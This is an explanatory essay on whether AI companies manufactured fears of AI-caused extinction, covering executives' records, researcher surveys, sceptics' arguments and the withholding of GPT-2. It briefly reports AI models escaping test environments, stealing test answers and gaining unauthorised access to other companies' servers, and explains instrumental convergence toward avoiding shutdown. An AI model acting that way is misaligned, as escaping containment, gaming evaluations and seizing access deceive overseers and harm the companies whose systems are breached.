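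Alexander has a side in this debate. He belongs to the rationalist community, an online circle that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings and did much to spread the fear of AI. He also helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with two endings, one of which is human extinction. The journalist Garrison Lovely had made a more cautious version of the argument in December 2024. He compared what the heads of the largest technology companies say about extinction and found most dismiss the risk. He thought the executives who do warn of it had long believed in the risk and had begun to sound more cheerful as their companies grew.

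### Witnesses outside the companies

Alexander relies mainly on Hinton and Bengio. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 50 per cent. Alexander writes that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company. This is fair to Bengio, a professor in Montreal, but wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google for ten years until he resigned in 2023, as Alexander himself mentions.

Hinton is a former insider, which arguably makes him a better witness. He knows how an AI company works, and since he left he has had no product to sell and no licence to protect. Andreessen's remark about inventors who boast by confessing could still apply to him, but the charges about sales and regulatory capture fit him badly. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion by Alexander's figure, so the prizewinner with the largest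 business is the calmest of the three. Three people are too few to show a pattern, and their disagreement shows that eminence doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

Beyond the famous names, Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10 per cent chance. He also points to people who left OpenAI. Paul Christiano quit in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit, and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024, even though he risked losing his shares.

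Alexander concludes from this that company employees are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders or former employees. A list of worried people can't show that, because it doesn't compare the rates in each group. But it does show that many well-informed people hold the fear without having a company's reasons to spread it. If so, the companies can't have invented the fear, although they may still use it.

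### What the executives said before they had companies

Warnings about AI are older than the industry. In a 1951 talk Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, reasoned that a machine cleverer than any human could design still cleverer machines. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

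None of these men had an AI product to sell. But a company can use an old fear as easily as a new one, so the executives' own early statements are better evidence of what they believe.

Alexander's main evidence is a conversation on 27 October 2013, when Dario Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Amodei and two others met Yudkowsky and a colleague to argue about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works on the dangers of superintelligence. The edited 62-page transcript (MIRI, 2014) confirms that Amodei was discussing world-ending AI years before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, and when he had no job in technology.

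"The exact same warnings" is too strong, because the transcript doesn't show Amodei giving the warnings he gives now. He took the subject seriously, but he spent much of the day disputing Yudkowsky's reasons for alarm, and he never warned that AI would destroy humanity. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile, then covers the universe with smiley faces once it is powerful enough. Amodei answered that this "seems like a very strangely written AI", and MIRI's summary (2014) lists him among those who found the whole class of failures implausible. He suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world might first make some mistake that crippled them. He also thought that it shouldn't be too hard to inspect the internal state of an AI built only to answer questions.

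By July 2017 he was more worried. He was working on safety at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with almost nothing to sell. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, that he saw no reason in principle why an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) couldn't destroy humanity. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* quotes him as saying this deserved attention "at the very least as a tail risk", meaning an unlikely but disastrous outcome. He also said in the interview that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they would cooperate, which is close to what he asked for in September 2026.

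According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's notes from the same month, Amodei thought the most valuable safety research also helped with present problems, and that people could pursue it like any other work in machine learning.

Amodei's private conduct that year fits what he was saying in public. According to a *New Yorker* account quoted by Alexander, Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley proposed to the executives a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

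Amodei was a doubter in 2013, worried about a tail risk in 2017, and by 2026 was talking of danger within months. An honest man might well change his views this way as he watched the technology improve. But his financial stake in it grew over the same years, and the trend alone is not enough to tell which explains the change. The early record does rule out that he took up the subject to sell Claude.

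Sam Altman's record is more awkward for the defenders. In February 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he asked governments to regulate it. OpenAI did not yet exist, but by May he had suggested to Elon Musk, in an email later made public in court, that since nobody could stop AI it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. In June he said that AI would most likely end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

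Then his tone changed. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and the only drawback he specified in a September 2024 essay was disruption to jobs. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he and other OpenAI leaders were describing a frightening, uncontrollable phase of AI. A sceptic can say that Altman used fear while OpenAI needed talent and donations and dropped it once the company had customers. Or he may have changed his mind twice as the evidence changed. His statements fit both accounts, so Amodei is probably a better example for anyone defending the executives as a group.

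### Would the plot make sense?

Lovely's comparison is the best support for the claim that the plot would be foolish. If frightening people about AI were good business, the companies with the most to gain should be doing it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies in late 2024 were technology firms, but among the current heads of such firms, Lovely found only Musk saying outright that AI could end humanity. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the fear overhyped, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving.

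Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* that Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. Zuckerberg had a strong incentive to judge the effect of such warnings correctly, and he privately concluded that fear was bad for business.

But he was judging from the position of Facebook, which already had a profitable product. A young company that must raise billions before it has much revenue needs investors to believe in an unprecedented payoff, so talk of an all-powerful technology may help it more than it helps an established company. Lovely's comparison makes it unlikely that fear serves the whole industry, but it doesn't settle whether fear has served OpenAI and Anthropic. At least one critic, Kayser-Bril, doubts that there was any plot.

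Meanwhile, the companies' opponents have used the warnings to argue for restrictions. When Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September 2026 that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, he argued that the people building it admit the danger. The bill has not become law, so it has not yet restricted the companies. But an executive who wanted light regulation took a considerable risk by giving Sanders this argument.

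### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt".

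He could say so with some authority because he had given up his shares in Anthropic. Employees must stay six months before any shares are theirs to keep, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios.

The same interview limits what his resignation can prove. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell stock to the public. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. In his posts, he was therefore making a prediction and reporting what his colleagues believed, not exposing a particular misdeed.

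His colleagues' reaction may be better evidence than the posts. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the research on making AI systems do what people intend, at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he replied in public that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, quotes Amodei as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Companies seldom respond to a damaging resignation by endorsing it. But Anthropic markets itself as the careful laboratory, and denying the danger would have contradicted years of its own statements.

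### What the staff say in private

If the companies had manufactured the fear, we would expect their employees to talk differently in private, as tobacco company employees did. In a second *Scoop*, on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported on internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, using more than two dozen sources. The sources said that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models inside the company, offer the public only narrower products, or stop training stronger models. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed.

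This suggests the opposite, since staff appear to be at least as alarmed in private as their employers are in public. An employee at one of the companies had earlier told Lovely something similar, having discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and found the concern was usually genuine.

The Axios report is fairly strong evidence that the fear is real among the staff, though not of what executives do with it. People who talk to Axios expect the public to read what they say, and "too powerful to release" flatters a company that is about to sell shares, some of which many of these employees presumably own. But a story in which staff at two rival companies consider stopping the work altogether would be an odd way to raise the share price.

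### Cheap warnings and costly ones

Coxon's resignation persuades people more than a chief executive's essay does because it is a *costly signal*, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would be unlikely to make the sacrifice it requires. A calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows the difference. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates about real people.

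Suppose an observer thinks an AI worker is equally likely to be sincere or merely strategic. The observer sees the worker act and estimates how probable that act would be in each case. Because the starting odds are even, the observer's new probability that the worker is sincere is the probability of the act if the worker is sincere, divided by the sum of the two probabilities.

| What the worker does | Probability if sincere | Probability if strategic | Belief in sincerity, from 50% |
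|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a public warning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| Resigns and forfeits equity | 0.05 | 0.005 | 91% |
| Keeps the job | 0.95 | 0.995 | 49% |

A warning barely changes the observer's estimate of how likely a worker is to be sincere, because strategic workers also give warnings. A resignation raises that estimate to 91 per cent because, although few workers of either kind resign, sincere ones are ten times as likely to do so in this example.

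The result depends heavily on the smallest number in the table, the 0.005 probability of a strategic resignation. Coxon lost shares he had not yet earned, but he kept his OpenAI shares and gained a vast audience. If such rewards raised that probability fourfold to 0.02, the belief would rise only to 71 per cent. Either way, the calculation applies only to Coxon and doesn't show that Amodei is sincere.

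### Why a believer might keep building

Critics often argue that people who really believed the warnings would stop work. In the example, keeping the job hardly counts against a worker's sincerity, because the example assumes that 95 per cent of sincere people stay. If half of them would leave, seeing a worker stay would lower the observer's belief in that worker's sincerity to 33 per cent. The strength of the critics' argument therefore depends on what a sincere person would do, and in the autumn of 2026 several people who take the danger seriously were arguing about that.

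In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposes the view that worried companies and employees must "stop unilaterally" and "raise awareness". He would prefer a global pause. If governments can't arrange one, he wants the companies that care most about safety to be in the lead. They could then stop just short of superintelligence and use their head start for safety research until less careful rivals are about to catch up. This plan gives frightened researchers and chief executives a reason to stay at their companies.

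Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" not to stop. He also argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that public resignations obviously work. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's plan is in practice the same as an openly nationalistic race, in which the good side must build dangerous AI before the bad side does.

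Buterin's point matters for judging motives because an outsider can't tell from a company's conduct which of the two plans it is following. Alexander's plan also benefits the people who adopt it, since they keep their salaries and shares while they carry it out. They aren't necessarily lying, but people easily find sincere reasons to do what makes them money.

Companies can also show that they take their warnings seriously by giving up revenue or a lead. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, the journalist Judd Legum (2026) called the remedies in Amodei's September essay "relatively toothless" and found no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own development. Amodei had asked leading companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have, and to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Anthropic gave up very little by asking for these limits,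 though it would lose something if they came into force.

### Sincere people can be wrong

Some critics accept that the fear is genuine but still object to it. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Faine Greenwood (2026), who writes about drones, asks readers to imagine that governments had ignored aviation safety experts and paid young enthusiasts to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The enthusiasts in Greenwood's analogy believe what they say, but they take money and attention from people who understand crashes.

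The satire works only if the danger is as silly as the dogs. It became less convincing in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic followed OpenAI in announcing that its models had broken out of test environments. Safety researchers can study such incidents, and the dog researchers have nothing comparable. Greenwood is still right that conviction doesn't make someone an expert and that a sincere movement can misdirect public money.

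Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that leave AI less transparent and in fewer hands. Other critics attribute roughly the same effects to regulatory capture. On Reason's account, they can occur without anyone lying.

### A small circle and its donors

Alexander counts outsiders as independent witnesses, but some of them have been talking to the insiders for years. MIRI described Amodei and the two men who came with him in 2013 as "members of the effective altruism community". One of the two, Holden Karnofsky, ran the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time. He later married Amodei's sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president, and joined the company.

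The warnings and the companies also share some funders. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute. He also invested early in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Yudkowsky's blog posts had persuaded him of the danger. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a large donor to effective altruism, also invested in Anthropic. Tallinn was among the first backers of LawZero, the safety nonprofit that Bengio now runs.

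People who read the same blogs and take money from the same donors tend to agree, so a hundred of them don't provide a hundred independent judgements. Friendships may also have made them less critical of AI companies. *What just happened?*, an essay from inside the movement, faults the movement for its "lack of criticism of AGI companies until recently".

Shared funding is a good reason to give less weight to the number of people issuing warnings, but it doesn't explain all of their warnings. Turing, Wiener and Good wrote decades before any of these organisations existed. Hinton spent his career on neural networks and reached his conclusion after seeing what they had become able to do. Bengio raised the alarm two years before LawZero was founded.

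### The people who warned and the race they helped to start

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, made a harsher criticism in Salon in 2024, arguing that no group has done more to speed up the race to AGI than the people who say it will kill us.

Most of the evidence is about who introduced whom. In 2006 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on superhuman AI, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010. Hassabis then went to Thiel's house to ask for money, and Thiel put $1.85 million into the company that became DeepMind. A year later Legg wrote on LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky had created, that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Altman has since written that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.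 He joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

Torres thinks many of the frightened people who did this expected somebody to build AGI eventually and thought they would do it most safely. Torres writes that they now resemble someone who drills a hole in a boat and then says everyone will drown unless he becomes captain.

This history makes the charge of manufactured fear less plausible, because some of the founders were afraid of AI before they started their companies, and started them partly for that reason. But it also damages their credibility, because it is very convenient for an ambitious person to believe that the world is in danger and that they should therefore raise a billion dollars and build the dangerous thing themselves. Someone can believe this sincerely and still deserve little trust as a judge of what should happen next.

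Torres goes too far in suggesting that there would probably be no race without these people. In 2012, Hinton and two students showed that neural networks could recognise images much better than existing methods, and Google and Facebook were soon hiring neural network researchers. Large companies would have competed over such a useful technology anyway, though perhaps later and with less talk of superintelligence.

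### Honest and still an advertisement

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, takes a position between the two sides. Coxon insisted that the fear was not a marketing stunt. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) answers that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". The risks may be real even if there may also be real rewards from selling shares in a trillion-dollar company. Serazio considers Coxon's and Amodei's worries part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

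Those last words make his position much easier to defend than a claim of conspiracy. He can accept everything Alexander says about 2013 and everything Coxon gave up, because neither affects what an investor hears. For the same reason, no evidence of sincerity could refute him. His claim depends on how buyers and investors respond to warnings, and he argues that it is plausible without citing sales or share prices.

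One of Serazio's own observations counts against the strongest version of the argument. He has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. The commercials promote AI as a way to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter or a eulogy. In advertising they pay for and control, AI companies seem to prefer to present their products as help with everyday tasks.

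## What surveys of AI researchers show

If AI companies invented the fear of extinction, it should be rare among researchers they don't employ. Surveys of the whole profession test this better than a list of worried experts does. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, where Katja Grace asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

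### Four rounds of the same questions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the survey. The team invited everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They sent invitations to 18,459 working addresses, offering $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and received 2,778 responses (15 per cent).

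The survey asked respondents for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent received one of three versions of the question at random, to test how much the wording mattered.

| Cause and period named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
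| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the version of the question, put the probability at 10 per cent or more. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. In a separate question, respondents divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run results of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for the worst result was again 5 per cent, and 38 per cent of respondents gave it at least 10 per cent. But 68 per cent thought good results more likely than bad ones.

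News headlines in January 2024 reported this as a 5 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected. The headlines simplified the result, because the question also covered disasters that people would survive. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5 per cent refers to literal extinction. The respondents were not typical doomsayers, since more than half thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Among eleven dangers that Grace and colleagues listed, the most widespread worry was the spread of false information, which 86 per cent considered worthy of substantial or extreme concern.

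The dates of the surveys matter more here than the exact percentages. In 2016, when OpenAI was less than a year old and Anthropic did not exist, researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad result was already 5 per cent. In the 2022 survey, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the mean answer to the first question in the table was 15.7 per cent. Over the next year the heads of the big AI companies signed the extinction statement, which made news around the world. In October 2023 the mean was 16.2 per cent. On the separate question about long-run results, the share of researchers who gave at least 10 per cent to the worst one fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The companies' warnings of 2023 evidently did not cause the researchers' concern. Even earlier, in 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom gave a questionnaire to four groups of experts, partly to learn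 what risks the experts saw in machines as capable as people (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

In 2026 Grace and colleagues released the results of their 2024 survey, which Alexander cites. The 1,580 respondents had presented papers at big AI conferences. Over half of them put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so the median was at least 10 per cent. This may not be a rise, because one version of the question had already produced a median of 10 per cent in 2023. Alexander also reports that 72 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 70 per cent in 2023.

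Opinion about the pace of AI development seems to have changed more. In 2023, 35 per cent of respondents said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 per cent preferred faster progress. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025) in April 2025, four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 per cent were in favour. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The three surveys asked different questions of different people, so the trend is only suggestive. The latest survey also followed the break-in at Hugging Face and the companies' own calls for a slowdown, either of which could have changed people's minds. The AI Impacts surveys suggest that unease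 was never "confined to a small group of safety campaigners", as Sandle implies it once was.

### Academics and company staff

In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that academics and industry researchers gave the same median probability, 5 per cent, to human extinction or disempowerment. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about the best outcome, giving it a median of 13 per cent against the academics' 10. The answers were anonymous, so nobody could have used them to promote an employer, and they show no sign that industry staff exaggerated the danger for commercial reasons.

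In this comparison, "industry" included everyone from OpenAI's staff to researchers at companies that merely use AI, and Grace and colleagues did not separate the frontier companies from the rest. They also invited only people who had recently published, which excluded employees whose companies keep their results secret. The survey therefore can't show whether people at Anthropic are more worried than professors are. But many professors were worried, which we would not expect if the industry had invented the fear. Some academics have company grants or hope for company jobs, but it's hard to see how an anonymous answer about extinction would help them get either.

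A small interview study does separate frontier staff from other researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, and the other fourteen worked at universities, nonprofits and other companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Even if all eleven current and former frontier employees were among the twenty, nine of the other fourteen must have been too.

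The academics were more sceptical than the frontier staff about explosive growth, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an ever faster rate. There are several possible explanations. Frontier staff may have seen more, people who expect an explosion may be keener to join a frontier company, and employees with shares have a reason to believe their product will transform the world. Interviews with 25 people can't show which explanation is right, especially since Field and colleagues had invited 182 and found ten of their interviewees through recommendations and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers.

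### The people who did not answer

The most serious objection to the AI Impacts surveys is that most of the people invited did not respond. Worried researchers may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about the future of AI, in which case the results would exaggerate how worried the profession is.

A short calculation shows how much could depend on this. Let *r* be the share of invited people who respond, *p* the share of responders who give extinction at least 10 per cent, and *q* the same share among non-responders. The true share among everyone invited is then

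*rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*.

If 15 per cent of the researchers surveyed respond, and half of them put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, those worried responders make up 7.5 per cent of everyone surveyed. The survey doesn't directly measure how many non-responders are that worried, so the true share could be anywhere from 7.5 per cent, if none are, to 92.5 per cent, if all are. Reporting the result as "half of AI researchers" assumes that non-responders resemble responders. If they are only half as likely to be worried, the true share is about 29 per cent.

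The range is probably wider for the 2024 survey. Grace mentions in passing that tens of thousands of people did not respond. If only the 1,580 researchers in Alexander's account took part, the response rate was at most about 8 per cent, and the true share could in principle be anywhere from 4 to 96 per cent.

These extremes are unrealistic. In their invitation, Grace and colleagues said only that the 2023 survey was about "the future of AI progress", so most recipients could not have known that it would ask about extinction. Sceptics annoyed by the subject could have quit when they reached it, but 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. AI Impacts calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least concerned, the median would still have been 5 per cent.

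Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61 per cent as likely to respond as the average person invited, women 66 per cent, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69 per cent. In the journal version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues write that "most groups responded at similar rates", which understates these differences. The shortage of highly cited researchers matters most, because readers may care more about the opinions of leading scientists. The shortage of industry researchers matters less here, because it means the survey mainly represents people outside the companies. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median risk, of 10 per cent, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the overall figure.

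The best evidence comes from respondents who had barely thought about the subject. Someone who can't remember considering the social effects of superhuman machines is unlikely to have joined a survey in order to warn about them. The median answer of those who had given the matter little or very little thought was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample. Those who had thought about it a lot gave 9 per cent. (One table in the 2023 preprint has 71 per cent of the second group giving more than a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Another table gives the same group a median of 5 per cent for that outcome, and both can't be right.)

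For comparison, the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience, who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, almost the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent before the speakers began. The audience differed from the researchers in other ways, and two years of AI progress separated the surveys. Still, a sample mainly of people drawn by the topic would probably answer more like that audience than like the researchers surveyed in 2023.

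None of this rules out a milder bias. The invitations linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organisers, which a researcher who dislikes the AI safety movement might have recognised. In 2024 Grace let people explain why they were declining. Only twelve did, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from such research, such as attention to long-term risks at the expense of other problems.

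The surveys also depend on some of the movement's donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, paid for the 2023 round, and Grace and colleagues thank Jaan Tallinn, among others, for his help. Grace replies that she has little reason to please anyone because money for this work is easy to find, and that much of it went on paying respondents to reduce bias. Her first point is the weaker one, because a researcher can share her funders' outlook without trying to please them. The published questions and anonymised answers are a better safeguard, since critics can check both.

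### Do AI researchers know how to forecast this?

Even a perfect sample would only show what researchers believe. Some of their answers contradict one another, so readers should be wary of the exact numbers. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than all of the ways together. Yet the group asked about losing control gave a higher median than the group asked about AI advances in general, probably because naming a specific cause makes the danger easier to imagine.

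Answers about timing were even less consistent. Respondents in 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but when Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. The 2047 date was thirteen years earlier than the one researchers had given in 2022. Such a large change in fourteen months suggests that the earlier forecast was unreliable.

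People's estimates of a small probability can depend on the examples that come with the question. In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. Some of them first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of almost a million. Many AI researchers who write "5 per cent" may also just mean "unlikely". Grace answers that someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5, and that a large share of respondents gave 10 per cent or more, which is hard to explain if they meant almost zero. She also notes that researchers who have thought longer about the subject give slightly higher figures, whereas Karger's result suggests they would give lower ones.

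Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have a more fundamental objection. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from crater counts and the laws of motion. Nobody has a record of other species that built superhuman machines, or a theory that predicts what happens to such species. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that a probability of AI catastrophe is a feeling expressed as a number, and that governments should not base costly restrictions on it.

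Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but denies that this makes them useless. However poor the forecasts are, the surveys show that some people who work on AI worry about extinction. People used to say that none did, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax. She adds that governments can't avoid guessing, because leaving a technology alone also rests on a guess about its dangers. This is a good defence of asking researchers what they think, but it gives a government no reason to treat an estimate of 5 per cent differently from one of 1 or 20.

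Building AI systems and predicting their effects on society are also different skills. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared AI specialists with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting political and economic events. The median specialist gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent. Both groups underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, the superforecasters by more. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the specialists had given a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2 per cent. This one result can't show who is right about extinction, but it suggests that a good record in predicting politics doesn't carry over easily to AI, which makes the superforecasters' lower estimate a weaker reason to discount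 the specialists' fear.

### Why some experts think the risk is small

Informed people disagree widely about the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of catastrophe, known in slang as "P(doom)", that run from below 0.01 per cent, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that avoiding being switched off and acquiring resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal. Much of the argument for extinction risk depends on this idea.

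The experts least familiar with such concepts were also the least concerned. Field's result may mean that researchers become worried once they understand the arguments. It may equally mean that researchers who find the subject implausible don't read about it. In either case, many respondents to these surveys know a great deal about AI but rather little about the argument they are judging.

The best-known sceptics have debated the subject for years, so ignorance can't explain their views. LeCun told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that talk of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argues that language models have no real understanding of the physical world and can't plan, so developing them further will not produce a superhuman mind. He also thinks that the wish to dominate others evolved in social animals and doesn't come with intelligence. He expects engineers to choose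 machines' goals and to make the machines safe through gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines. LeCun has a commercial interest here too, because his new company is developing an alternative to language models. Believers in instrumental convergence reply that a machine with no wish to dominate could still seek control if it had a goal that people might interfere with.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, joined LeCun against Bengio in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. She has long objected to stories in which a machine can outwit everyone on Earth but can't understand what people meant when they gave it a task. Real intelligence, she argues, includes common sense. Her objection works against older thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's universe of smiley faces, but less well against a machine that understands what people want and does something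 else. In July 2026, OpenAI's models stole the answers even though they probably had enough information to work out that their testers did not want them to.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) relies on the historical record instead. El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed a machine that designs better machines in the sixty years since I. J. Good described one. El Louadi added that human researchers had supplied every major new design, and that companies were paying more and more for each improvement, whereas a self-improving system should have made progress cheaper. Part of this was soon out of date, because by June 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. But writing code under human direction is still some way from the runaway process Good imagined, and El Louadi is right that rising costs count against the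 idea that such a process had already begun in 2025.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the sceptical argument that is easiest to check against events. It compares AI with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety depends on how much power people give a system, and that organisations will not let AI make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They would therefore put more effort into ordinary defences, such as better computer security, than into making sure that no model ever has bad aims. The break-in at Hugging Face supports their case for ordinary defences, which stopped it. But it weakens their claim that safety depends on the power people give a system, because OpenAI's models gained access to other companies' servers on their own.

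## Whether talk of danger brings companies money

Surveys of researchers can't test the sales argument that a product which sounds dangerous also sounds valuable, because a company could profit from repeating a fear that thousands of professors share. Better evidence is what happened to orders, investment and share prices after a company warned about one of its own models. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and postponed the training of its next model in November, eleven days after it began selling shares to the public.

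### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI presented GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs in a similar style. OpenAI published only the smallest version and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others online and write spam in bulk. At the time, Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI and Jack Clark ran its policy work, so two of Anthropic's future founders had a part in the decision.

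Newspapers described an AI too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hyping a familiar line of research as new.

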